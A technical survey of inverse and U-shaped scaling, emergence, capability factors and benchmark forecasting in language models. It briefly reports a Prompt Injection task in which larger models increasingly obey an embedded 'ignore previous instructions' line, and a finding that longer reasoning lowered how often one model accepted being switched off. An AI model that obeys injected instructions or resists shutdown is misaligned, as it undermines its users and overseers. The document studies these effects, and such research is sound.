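- **Strong priors.** A model repeats what it memorised in training instead of following the prompt. Memo Trap asks for a quote ending in "heavy" that starts "Absence makes the heart grow", and larger models prefer "fonder". Resisting Correction, Redefine and Prompt Injection also belong here.
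- **Unwanted imitation.** A model copies human mistakes. Modus Tollens asks whether "John has no pet" follows from "if John has a pet, he has a dog" and "John has no dog". It does, but people often get such inferences wrong.
- **Distractor tasks.** A model does an easier task that resembles the real one. In Sig Figs, it rounds to two decimal places instead of two significant figures. The others are NeQA, Into the Unknown and Pattern Match Suppression.
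- **Misleading examples.** The worked examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule, as in Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra.

These causes are hypotheses based on the tasks and the curves, and the contest did not test them separately.

NeQA is an existing multiple-choice test with "not" inserted into each question. In one item, the model has to pick what a beagle is not a type of, "dog" or "pigeon". The smallest models scored about 50%, which is chance. Larger models had learned that beagles are dogs but didn't account for the "not", so they chose answers like "dog" and scored below 50%. In many model families, this began at about 10²² training FLOPs.

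In Hindsight Neglect, a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. In the ten worked examples, everyone who took a good bet won and everyone who took a bad one lost. In the final question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average, but David happens to win, so the right answer is that it was a bad decision. A model that has learned the rule "winners decided well" from the examples gets this wrong every time, while a model too weak to detect the rule gets it right about half the time.

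### Curves that turned back up

Jason Wei, who had led the 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities, tested the winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six were U-shaped, with scores that fell and then recovered, and one improved throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent on six of the tasks. In the last column, the prompt included one worked example with its reasoning written out.

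| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 99.99 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 83.4 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |

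Some of these curves are only loosely U-shaped. Of the six tasks labeled U-shaped, only Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs ended higher than they started. On NeQA, which offers two answers per question, the largest PaLM still did worse than guessing.

On several tasks, asking models to write out their reasoning helped far more than increasing their size did, so part of the inverse scaling came from the researchers' prompts. The right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores either 100% or 0%, and the smallest model's perfect score means little.

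GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, but scored lower than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap. Reasoning models did better still in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most scores on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra were nearly perfect.

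These models differ from PaLM in size, post-training and use of written reasoning, so it is unclear which difference solved the problem. The organisers had published the datasets, so later models may have trained on them.

### The competing-skills account

Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains a true task and a distractor task. Small models can do neither, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, which leads them to the wrong answer, and large models can do the true task. Wei and colleagues called this speculative and did not test it.

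A simple formula puts numbers on the idea. Take a question with two options. Let *t* be the chance that the model applies the right skill. When it doesn't, let *d* be the chance that it follows the misleading cue and answers wrongly. Otherwise it guesses. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = t + (1-t)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(1-d)$$

A small model with *d* = 0 and *t* = 0 scores 50%. A larger model that has learned to follow the cue 80% of the time (*d* = 0.8) but still lacks the right skill (*t* = 0) scores 10%. A still larger model with *t* = 0.9 and the same *d* scores 91%. Accuracy can therefore fall as models grow, even when neither *d* nor *t* decreases.

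The formula also shows when accuracy stops falling. A small increase in *d* lowers accuracy by ½(1 − *t*) times the increase, and a small increase in *t* raises it by ½(1 + *d*) times the increase. At the start these effects are equal, so accuracy falls as long as the misleading skill grows faster than the right one. Once *d* has reached 0.8, the multiplier is 0.9 for *t* and at most 0.5 for *d*, so accuracy can rise even if the right skill grows more slowly than the misleading one. If *d* stays at 0.8, accuracy returns to 50% at *t* = 0.44. A score of 50% can therefore come from a model that has neither skill or from one that has the right skill nearly half the time.

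Hindsight Neglect fits this pattern. If the 8-billion-parameter PaLM had no grasp of expected value, its 20% accuracy implies *d* = 0.6. At that *d*, the two larger models' scores imply *t* = 0.31 and *t* = 0.85. But if the larger models always followed the cue when they lacked the right skill (*d* = 1), *t* would be 0.45 and 0.88. One accuracy figure per model can't determine both *t* and *d*, so testing the distractor skill separately would help, though Wei and colleagues warn that the two tasks may interact.

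Accuracy dropped from 46.7% to 20.0% between the two smallest PaLM models. A forecaster who extended a straight line through those points, against the logarithm of training compute, would have predicted 9% for the 62-billion-parameter model and zero for the largest, but they scored 44.8% and 88.3%. Assuming that every decline will reverse is no safer, because accuracy on Redefine fell with each increase in model size.

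### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Opposite trends can also cancel out and leave a flat score. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 open models on multiple-choice tests with reported jumps in performance. They divided the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the exam benchmark, into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each question as −(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability of the right option divided by the total probability of all the options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even guess among four options scores −0.56.

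As models grew, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, then rose again, while scores on the hardest questions fell and then recovered. Before the jump, scores on the easy questions were falling while scores on the hard ones rose, so the total stayed roughly flat. The jump began at about the scale where scores on the easy questions started to recover, because from then on both groups improved together. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern on six tests, including arithmetic and questions in Persian.

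They explain the hard questions by distraction. One question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow from. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave this answer an average probability of 18%. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". But they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever", so this example is weak evidence that the models missed the negation.

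For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent. In this known effect, a growing network first predicts new data better, then worse because it fits noise in its training data, and then better again once it is much larger.

Part of the pattern may be an artifact of how Wu and Lo measured difficulty. They used the scores of the models below the jump on each question. If those models tend to guess the same way, the questions they happen to guess right will count as easy. When somewhat larger models guess less confidently, they will score lower on the "easy" questions and higher on the "hard" ones, even if they have gained no relevant knowledge.

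The sample questions in the appendix show much the same pattern. On six of the easiest, the average probability of the right answer was 28% for Pythia with 70 million parameters, 57% with 160 million and 30% with a billion. On six of the hardest, the same models averaged 26%, under 8% and 18%. The billion-parameter model was fairly close to the 25% expected from random guessing on both sets.

This can't account for everything, since the pattern did not appear on three tests where scores rise steadily, including ARC and HellaSwag. The choice of score also matters. The falls disappeared on the arithmetic and Persian tests when Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the right option, without dividing by the total probability of all the options.

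### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method that uses only models below the jump:

1. Sort the questions by difficulty and split them into three groups.
2. Fit one curve to the scores of the easy group and another to those of the hard group, against the logarithm of training compute. The easy curve is a fifth-degree polynomial and the hard one is a parabola.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and take their average, on the assumption that the overall score lies between them.
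4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the smaller models.

For comparison, Wu and Lo fitted a single S-shaped curve to the accuracy of the same smaller models. On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise and the S-shaped curve did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. On a test of analogies, Slice-and-Sandwich overestimated the rise, while the S-shaped curve predicted none. They show only plots of these comparisons, without error figures, so it is hard to say how accurate the forecasts are beyond getting the direction right.

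The bigger problem is that the method uses knowledge of the jump it is supposed to predict. Wu and Lo found the threshold from the full accuracy curve, including the models past the jump, and then fitted to every model below it. For MMLU the threshold was about 3 × 10²² FLOPs. When they lowered the cutoff by a factor of 1.6, the fifth-degree fit failed, although a cubic still worked.

They also chose polynomials that match a pattern they already knew, in which both groups end up rising. Polynomials of higher degree than theirs forecast badly. Berti and colleagues similarly criticize the method's reliance on retrospective data, which may limit it on unseen tasks. A real forecaster would not know whether the largest available model was just below a threshold or a hundred times too small.

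### Losses that rise on particular tokens

Loss on the correct output can also get worse with scale, as it did on Prompt Injection, one of the prize tasks. The prompt asks the model to capitalise or repeat sentences without obeying any instructions in them, and the last sentence tells it to ignore its previous instructions. PaLM's loss was 0.3 at 1 billion parameters, 1.8 at 8 billion, 2.2 at 62 billion and 1.7 at 540 billion. The typical probability it gave the correct output therefore fell from 74% to 11%, then recovered slightly to 18%.

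In several other families, the loss improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs and then got worse, a pattern McKenzie and colleagues call inverted-U scaling. The smallest models couldn't copy the sentence, medium-sized ones could, and larger ones began to obey the injected instruction. Evaluations that stopped at 10²¹ FLOPs would have missed the decline.

Pretraining allows this because it minimizes the average loss. Suppose that the quote about absence ends in "fonder" 99 times out of 100 in the training text, and in "heavy" once. A larger model raises the probability of "fonder" from 60% to 98% and lowers that of "heavy" from 1% to 0.1%. The average loss falls by about 0.46 nats, while the loss on the rare ending rises by 2.3. An ideal predictor would also use an instruction to end the quote with "heavy", but such instructions are so rare that ignoring them barely raises the average loss.

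Performance on some tasks can also get worse during a training run. For example, models that had formed induction heads got worse at predicting tokens that break a pattern. In the contest's Pattern Match Suppression task, models had to break a repeating pattern, and accuracy dropped sharply at around a billion training tokens in every Anthropic model except the smallest, where it dropped later. Results on other tasks were less regular. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's accuracy rose and fell several times in one run.

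### Board games

Inverse scaling in games seems to have a different cause. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained versions with networks of increasing size on four games. In Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength followed a power law in network size. In Oware and Checkers, it followed a power law up to a certain size and then fell. Other Oware players trained with different settings were stronger than the largest ones, so the largest ones had not reached perfect play.

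In Oware and Checkers, players remove pieces until one has none left, so many games pass through the same few positions near the end. These endings are easy and matter little, but they are among the most common positions in the training data. In Oware, larger networks predicted results better than smaller ones from endings but worse from openings. During training, the largest network's error on endings kept falling, while its error on openings fell, levelled off and then rose as it partly forgot what it had learned.

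Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the value of an opening changes as the players improve, while the value of an ending stays fixed. That would make the effect specific to learning from self-play, since pretraining text doesn't change in response to the model. The evidence is weaker for Checkers, where endings come to dominate the data more gradually. Removing all late moves from the Oware training data did not solve the problem, so game positions are probably only a rough stand-in for the skills involved.

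### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more compute when it answers, by writing a longer chain of reasoning. This usually helps, but Gema and colleagues built tasks on which it hurts. In one, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with larger reasoning budgets.

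In another experiment, the researchers set no length budget, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1 scored 70% on its shortest answers and 30% on its longest. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. R1's accuracy did not fall in this way when the researchers set the budgets.

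The results also depended on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 stayed almost perfect on the probability version. When Gema's team asked models to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led several of them to rely on sleep and stress instead of hours of study. Giving them a few worked examples largely fixed this. On questions about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Performance on most of the prize tasks did not decline with longer reasoning, so the tasks on which models do worse with more training compute are mostly different from those on which they do worse with more reasoning.

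### Results from 2026

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (April 2026) tested models of up to 405 billion parameters and found inverse scaling on 115 problems, 7.7% of those tested. Small models scored 66.1% on these problems and large models 41.5%. We can learn little from the size of this gap, because the researchers selected the problems on which large models did worse. They attribute the failures to the prompts rather than to a loss of ability.

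*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares smaller and larger versions of models that process images as well as text, and examines 375 cases in which the larger one did worse on some type of question. When both models reasoned step by step, the median net loss fell from 8 to 0, but about a quarter of the cases still had a net loss of 5 or more. Some of this improvement would probably have appeared on any retest, because cases chosen for a bad result tend to look better the second time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the cases that persisted, which might reflect distraction, differences in training data, or benchmark questions that one model had already seen.

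### What theories of emergence would have to add

In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, scale only adds quanta, and no quantum raises the loss on a token. The model can therefore explain why a score stays flat and then jumps, but not why it falls. The product rule for combined skills has the same limit, because improving a component skill can only improve the combined score. To explain a fall, these theories need a further assumption, either that a skill that helps on most text can hurt on some of it, or that networks forget.

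The quantization model can produce a U-shape under the first assumption. If the misleading skill is useful on 30 times as many tokens as the right one, the network learns the misleading skill from a thirtieth as much data, and accuracy stays low over a 30-fold range of training text.

Besides competition between skills, a drop in the share of successful training runs can make larger models do worse on average. Zhao and colleagues trained many small transformers on a counting task and found that average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, the average rose steadily with width. The overall average dipped because the share of such runs fell and then recovered. With only one run at each size, a researcher could not tell this dip from one caused by a misleading skill.

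If competing skills cause a score to fall, the decline mostly reflects how quickly the models are learning the wrong skill. Predicting when the score will recover would require knowing how often a skill they haven't learned yet is used.

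## What counts as a single capability

PaLM's accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, the betting task, fell and then recovered as the model grew, probably because one score mixed two skills. Most tests mix several skills, so the scale at which an ability appears depends on what a forecaster counts as the ability.

### One word problem, several scales

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school maths problems that take between two and eight steps to solve. For example, a problem might ask how many bags a baker needs after making four trays of 12 rolls, selling 30 rolls and packing the rest in bags of six. The answer takes three steps: a multiplication, a subtraction and a division.

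Suppose that a family of models gets each step right with a probability that rises with training compute, and that the steps succeed independently. The single-step figures in the table are invented, and the others are calculated from them. The last column is for a benchmark with equal numbers of two-, four- and eight-step problems.

| Training FLOPs | One step | Two-step problems | Four-step problems | Eight-step problems | Benchmark |
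|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 10²³ | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% | 33% |
| 10²⁴ | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% | 63% |
| 10²⁵ | 97% | 94% | 89% | 78% | 87% |

If we count a model as able to do a task once it succeeds half the time, these models can do a single step at 10²² FLOPs, the benchmark at about 4 × 10²³ and eight-step problems at about 1.6 × 10²⁴. The eight-step problems take about 160 times as much compute as the single step, though only one quantity differs between the models. If we require 90% success instead, the single step takes 10²⁴ FLOPs and the benchmark takes more than the table covers.

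On real word problems, models may handle prices before percentages, so each type of question can have its own scale. A mechanism inside the network can appear at a different scale again. In the parity experiments, the relevant weights grew well before accuracy changed. A language model could likewise have a working circuit for multiplication before it reliably recognises that a story about trays requires multiplication. A researcher who looked for the circuit would then date the ability earlier than one who looked at scores.

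*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses "amalgamation" to mean making a test harder by packing more into each question. One example is an exercise of ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten are. It is much harder than one addition but requires no more skill in reasoning about quantities, so a low score underestimates the model's skill. By that standard, every column of the table tests the same ability. Someone who wants a model to prepare long invoices could reasonably count them as different abilities.

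### Factors behind the scores

Instead of choosing the units by hand, researchers can look at which test scores rise and fall together across many models. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human ability tests, treats a model's score on test *j* as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus a part specific to that test:

$$x_j = \sum_c \lambda_{jc}\,\theta_c + \varepsilon_j$$

Here *θ*<sub>c</sub> is the model's strength on factor *c*, and the loading *λ*<sub>jc</sub> is how much that factor matters for the test.

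*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the published scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 82% of the variance. GSM8K loaded 0.96 on reasoning and almost zero on the other two. The logarithm of model size correlated with comprehension at 0.70, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.49. This could mean that broad abilities grow at different rates, but with so few models the correlations' margins of error overlap widely.

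The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two models. Two versions of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-trained successor to GPT-3, scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it. The next-highest model scored 1.0, and 23 of the 29 models scored below zero, so the two InstructGPT models account for nearly 80% of the variation in the factor. Tests on which these two did unusually well would be grouped together even if they required different skills. That may be why the factor includes BBQ, a test for social bias, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Burnell and colleagues suggest instead that both tests require models to reason rather than rely on stored knowledge. They acknowledge that their factor model fit the data poorly, though a second, Bayesian analysis found much the same three groups.

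In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, a larger study of 60 models and 44 tasks, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors, which they call skills. GSM8K doesn't belong clearly to any one of them. It loads 0.46 on a skill for specialised knowledge, alongside medical and legal questions, and 0.39 on a skill for precision, alongside a test of faithful summaries. The eight skills were stable when the researchers left out 30% of the models, but some merged or disappeared with only six or seven factors. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the one correct number.

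Other analyses find a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a main component that accounts for 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. It also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, so the choice of benchmarks matters. The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. One common rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single test does. A stricter rule keeps only factors that account for more variance than those found in random data of the same size.

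Even after researchers settle the number, the data don't determine what each factor is. The model above predicts the correlations between tests from the matrix of loadings Λ, through the product ΛΛᵀ. Rotating the factors by any matrix *Q* leaves the product unchanged:

$$(\Lambda Q)(\Lambda Q)^{\mathsf T} = \Lambda Q Q^{\mathsf T} \Lambda^{\mathsf T} = \Lambda\Lambda^{\mathsf T}$$

Suppose a maths test has a loading of 0.8 on "reasoning" and 0.4 on "reading". Rotating the factors by about 27 degrees gives it a loading of 0.89 on one factor and zero on the other. The loadings of the other tests change too, and the new factors fit the scores exactly as well. Whether the maths test requires one ability or two therefore depends on the rotation. Researchers usually choose a rotation that gives each test large loadings on few factors, which makes the factors easier to name.

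### Whether a test measures what its name says

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores on two maths tests should correlate strongly with each other, and less strongly with scores on tests of something else. In Burnell and colleagues' data, GSM8K has a correlation of 0.96 with MATH, a set of harder maths problems, but 0.97 with BBQ, the bias test. We therefore can't tell from those scores alone that GSM8K measures maths.

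Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested factor analysis on a much larger sample of 4,395 open models and 19 question types from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. An ordinary analysis produced a dominant factor that explained 72% of the tests' shared variance. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was mostly a proxy for size. People have no design parameter that predicts their scores so well, so a method built for human tests can make size look like an ability.

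Kearns's alternative lets size influence every factor and relates ability to score by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. It has three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and each starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before:

- The earliest covers tasks such as counting objects and evaluating simple formulas.
- The next covers logic puzzles and, more strongly, sarcasm and judgements about causes.
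- The latest covers tasks that require keeping track of several changes, such as following shuffled objects.

This looks like a list of broad capabilities in order of appearance, but the evidence that size produced the dominant factor is weaker than it seems. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance. The curve alone was enough to break up the dominant factor. Changing the scoring scale can change how many abilities a set of models appears to have, just as it can make a jump appear or disappear.

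Kearns tested prediction by holding out one task at a time. The new method estimated the abilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task to learn how the abilities relate to it, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method that does not separate out the noise specific to each test and 3.56 for one that uses only size. The difference between the new method and the 1.47 method is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The thesis does not compare the abilities with anything outside BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns interpreted the factors afterwards, from the tasks that loaded highly on them.

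The answer can also depend on the type of analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether four benchmarks of professional and agentic work measure something that eight other benchmarks do not. The main analysis used 96 model configurations with scores on all 12. By a rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the four did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then predicted each of the four from the remaining 11 benchmarks. An average of those 11 scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This modest gain reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well overall. These results could be used to argue for or against treating "economic work" as a separate capability, though the three factors also predicted most of the other benchmarks better than the average did.

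Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that the benchmark measures the capability it is meant to measure.

### Rating what each question demands

Factors change with the sample of models. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by starting from the questions. They wrote 18 rating scales, from 0 to 5 and above, for demands such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and the volume of work. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on these scales. The researchers then used 15 models' answers to work out the level each model can manage on each scale.

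For example, a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its level on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. A longer version of the baker problem would demand more volume but about the same level of quantitative reasoning. Ratings like these predicted success on individual questions better than methods based on numerical representations of the text or on fine-tuned models, especially on new benchmarks.

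The scales also separate abilities that grow for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size, while models that write out long chains of reasoning scored higher on the reasoning scales. Forecasts from pretraining scale should therefore be more reliable for knowledge than for reasoning.

However, these ratings describe what a question appears to demand, and a network may answer it differently. A rater would probably give low levels to the question about what a beagle is not a type of, yet larger models got such questions wrong more often than small ones. Any scale that puts this question below the level of the larger models wrongly predicts that they will tend to answer it correctly.

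*SkillEval* (Arda and Zheng, 2026) combines the two approaches. A language model lists the skills that each question requires, and a statistical method from educational testing estimates how strong each model is in each skill. On 3,811 models and 9,523 questions, these estimates predicted answers to unseen questions more accurately than average scores did. The list of skills still depends on how the language model separates one skill from another.

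### Features that split

Researchers can also look for units inside a network. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary. These entries, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a topic.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and larger dictionaries tend to divide features into finer ones. Anthropic researchers saw this in 2023 in a small language model. In a small dictionary, one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three such features, one mostly for the letters, one mostly for the digits and one for strings that encoded ordinary text. A single feature for addition could likewise divide into features for adding prices, ages and distances.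 If those finer features formed at different scales, the scale at which "addition" appeared would depend on the size of the dictionary. The gradient clusters in the quantization model have the same weakness, since the researchers set their number at 400.

Induction heads are a better candidate for a natural unit, because researchers can define them by what they do and look for them in any transformer. But an induction head performs one simple operation, while solving a word problem probably involves many mechanisms. Similarly, predicting a token in the quantization model may require several quanta. Finding one mechanism would therefore not be enough to determine when the whole ability appeared.

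### When a model has a capability at all

Whichever unit a forecaster picks, they also need a rule for deciding whether a model has the capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability that a model solves a task within a fixed computing budget. If the probability is practically zero, the task is out of reach. If it is above a threshold, the model has the capability. If it is in between, a success could be a lucky guess.

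The right threshold depends on the use. Solving a problem once in a thousand attempts counts as an ability for someone who can check answers easily, such as a programmer with an automatic test, but it is useless to someone who needs a tax return to be right the first time.

Prompts cause a different difficulty, since the same model can fail with one and succeed with another. It is too generous to say that a model has an ability if at least one prompt makes it succeed reliably, because that prompt could contain the answer.

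Philosophers have often analysed human abilities as conditionals, so that "she can swim" means "she would succeed if she tried". The equivalent for language models is to judge only the outputs that are attempts at the task. An attempt in this sense need not involve intention. An answer is an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. This rule excludes answers that a model memorised or copied from the prompt. It also casts doubt on many correct answers, because in several studies cited by Kearns, rewording questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically.

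A critic can object that this rule makes it too easy to excuse failure. When a model ignores the "not" in a question, one evaluator could call the answer a failed attempt at that question, and another could call it a successful attempt at a different one. If evaluators may discard every wrong answer as a non-attempt, no result can show that an ability is missing. Evaluators would have to decide what counts as an attempt before seeing the answers. They would also have to report how many answers they excluded, because reliable success on the 2% of questions a model "attempts" is little evidence about the other 98%.

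Models trained to refuse certain requests are another hard case. The conditional analysis implies that such a model still has the ability, which seems right when a different prompt gets it to do the task. But if no prompt could make the model attempt the task, the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, although most people would say the model can't do the task.

Fine-tuning makes it even harder to say whether a model has a capability. A little training on the multiple-choice format would probably have raised the scores of the copies of a small Qwen model that got near zero on MMLU, but few people would say that it had taught them the subjects. With enough further training, almost any network could learn almost any task, so "able after fine-tuning" is meaningful only with a limit on the amount of training. Stating that limit in examples or FLOPs makes the claim testable,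 and the amount a model needs measures how far it is from an ability it doesn't yet show.

### A unit that a forecast can use

A unit of capability is useful for prediction only if it is defined before the new model exists and means the same thing in that model as in earlier ones. Features don't easily meet either condition, because researchers find them in networks that are already trained. A benchmark's questions are fixed, but its score can mean different things in different models, for instance if one was trained on the questions. Researchers estimate factors anew for each set of models. Rated demands come closest to meeting both conditions, because the rubric stays the same whichever models are tested.

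The case against a natural unit of capability is that the analyst's choices often determine the answer. Maimon's team found eight skills and other researchers found one. Rotations that fit the data equally well give different abilities, and a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. In the invented word-problem models, success per step rose smoothly, so the date at which the ability appeared depended on the required success rate. On this view, the scale at which "mathematical reasoning" appears depends on the definition and threshold chosen.

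The opposing argument is that a few broad factors are enough for forecasting. If one factor captures 75% to 90% of the differences between models, a forecaster who can predict it can predict most scores reasonably well without knowing where one skill ends and the next begins. Zhu's result supports this, since a plain average explained 77% of the variance on benchmarks it did not include. Forecasts from combinations of benchmark scores rely on the same regularity.

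That argument works for scores in the middle of the range, but it is much weaker for an ability at the chance floor. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores have no variance, so the test can't correlate with other tests and factor analysis can't assign it to a factor. Models also differ greatly in size and release date, which makes their scores on all tests rise together. In Zhu's data, release date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor. A factor that mostly reflects general progress can rank models well without predicting when one will first solve an eight-step problem.

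Someone who needs a forecast can avoid much of this dispute by specifying the tasks, the required success rate, the number of attempts, and the prompting and fine-tuning allowed. The specification doesn't have to identify a natural kind of skill, but two predictions can contradict each other only if they use the same specification. At a 50% success rate, the table shows that "able to solve word problems by 10²³ FLOPs" is true for two-step problems but false for four-step problems.

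## Extrapolating benchmark scores from smaller models

After choosing a benchmark and a required success rate, a forecaster can try to predict a large model's score from the scores of smaller ones. The usual method starts with a scaling ladder, a series of models that a developer trains with the same recipe at increasing scale. The forecaster fits a scaling law to these models' losses and a second curve that relates loss to benchmark score. To forecast a larger model's score, they extend the scaling law to predict its loss, then use the second curve to convert that loss into a score.

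The scaling law usually has the form that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed. If the developer always splits the compute *C* between model size and text in the best way, the formula reduces to

$$L(C) - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With the refitted Chinchilla exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor *E*. A common choice for the curve from loss to score is

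$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where *y* is the score, *x* is the loss on a fixed sample of text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. If *c* is −1, the score rises in a straight line with the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token.

Predicting a larger model's loss and then its benchmark score from that loss helps because models with the same loss tend to score alike, as they did in Du and colleagues' experiments. On some tests, though, scores stay flat until the loss falls below a threshold.

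### Errors in the predicted loss

Suppose a developer trains two models, one with ten times the compute of the other, and gets losses of 3.0 for the smaller and 2.5 for the larger. A power law with no floor passes through both points, and so does one with a floor of 1.5. A third model midway between them in log compute would barely help to choose between the laws, because their predictions there differ by only 0.014. At 100 times the compute of the larger model, the predicted loss is 1.74 without the floor and 1.94 with it. If the benchmark score rises by four points for every 0.1 that the loss falls, the two score forecasts differ by about eight points.

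Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found the same problem in real training runs. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude, but separate samples of runs gave very different floors. How the floors are fitted can even reverse a comparison between two designs. When two versions of the transformer each had their own floor, the laws predicted that one would eventually overtake the other at untested scales. When both versions shared a floor, they predicted that it never would.

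The accuracy of extrapolation also depends on how many training settings are tried. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each model size, they couldn't see a scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes the small models badly will therefore overstate their losses, which tends to make scale look more beneficial than it is.

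Careful tuning is practical at 34 million parameters, since one run at a billion takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at that size. But even with careful tuning, the loss floor can't be determined from the data until the loss begins to level off.

### How often scores follow the loss

Even an accurate prediction of a larger model's loss may not give an accurate prediction of its benchmark score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines an earlier study that had fitted curves from loss to score on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to fit.

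The 39% comes from one study's models and tasks, and it could easily differ with others. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second study and found that three had different trends in the two studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which offered the models a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular with a wider range of models, and scores on some of the 18 regular ones might jump or decline at a scale nobody had tested.

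The text used to measure loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the web collection RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4 text. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

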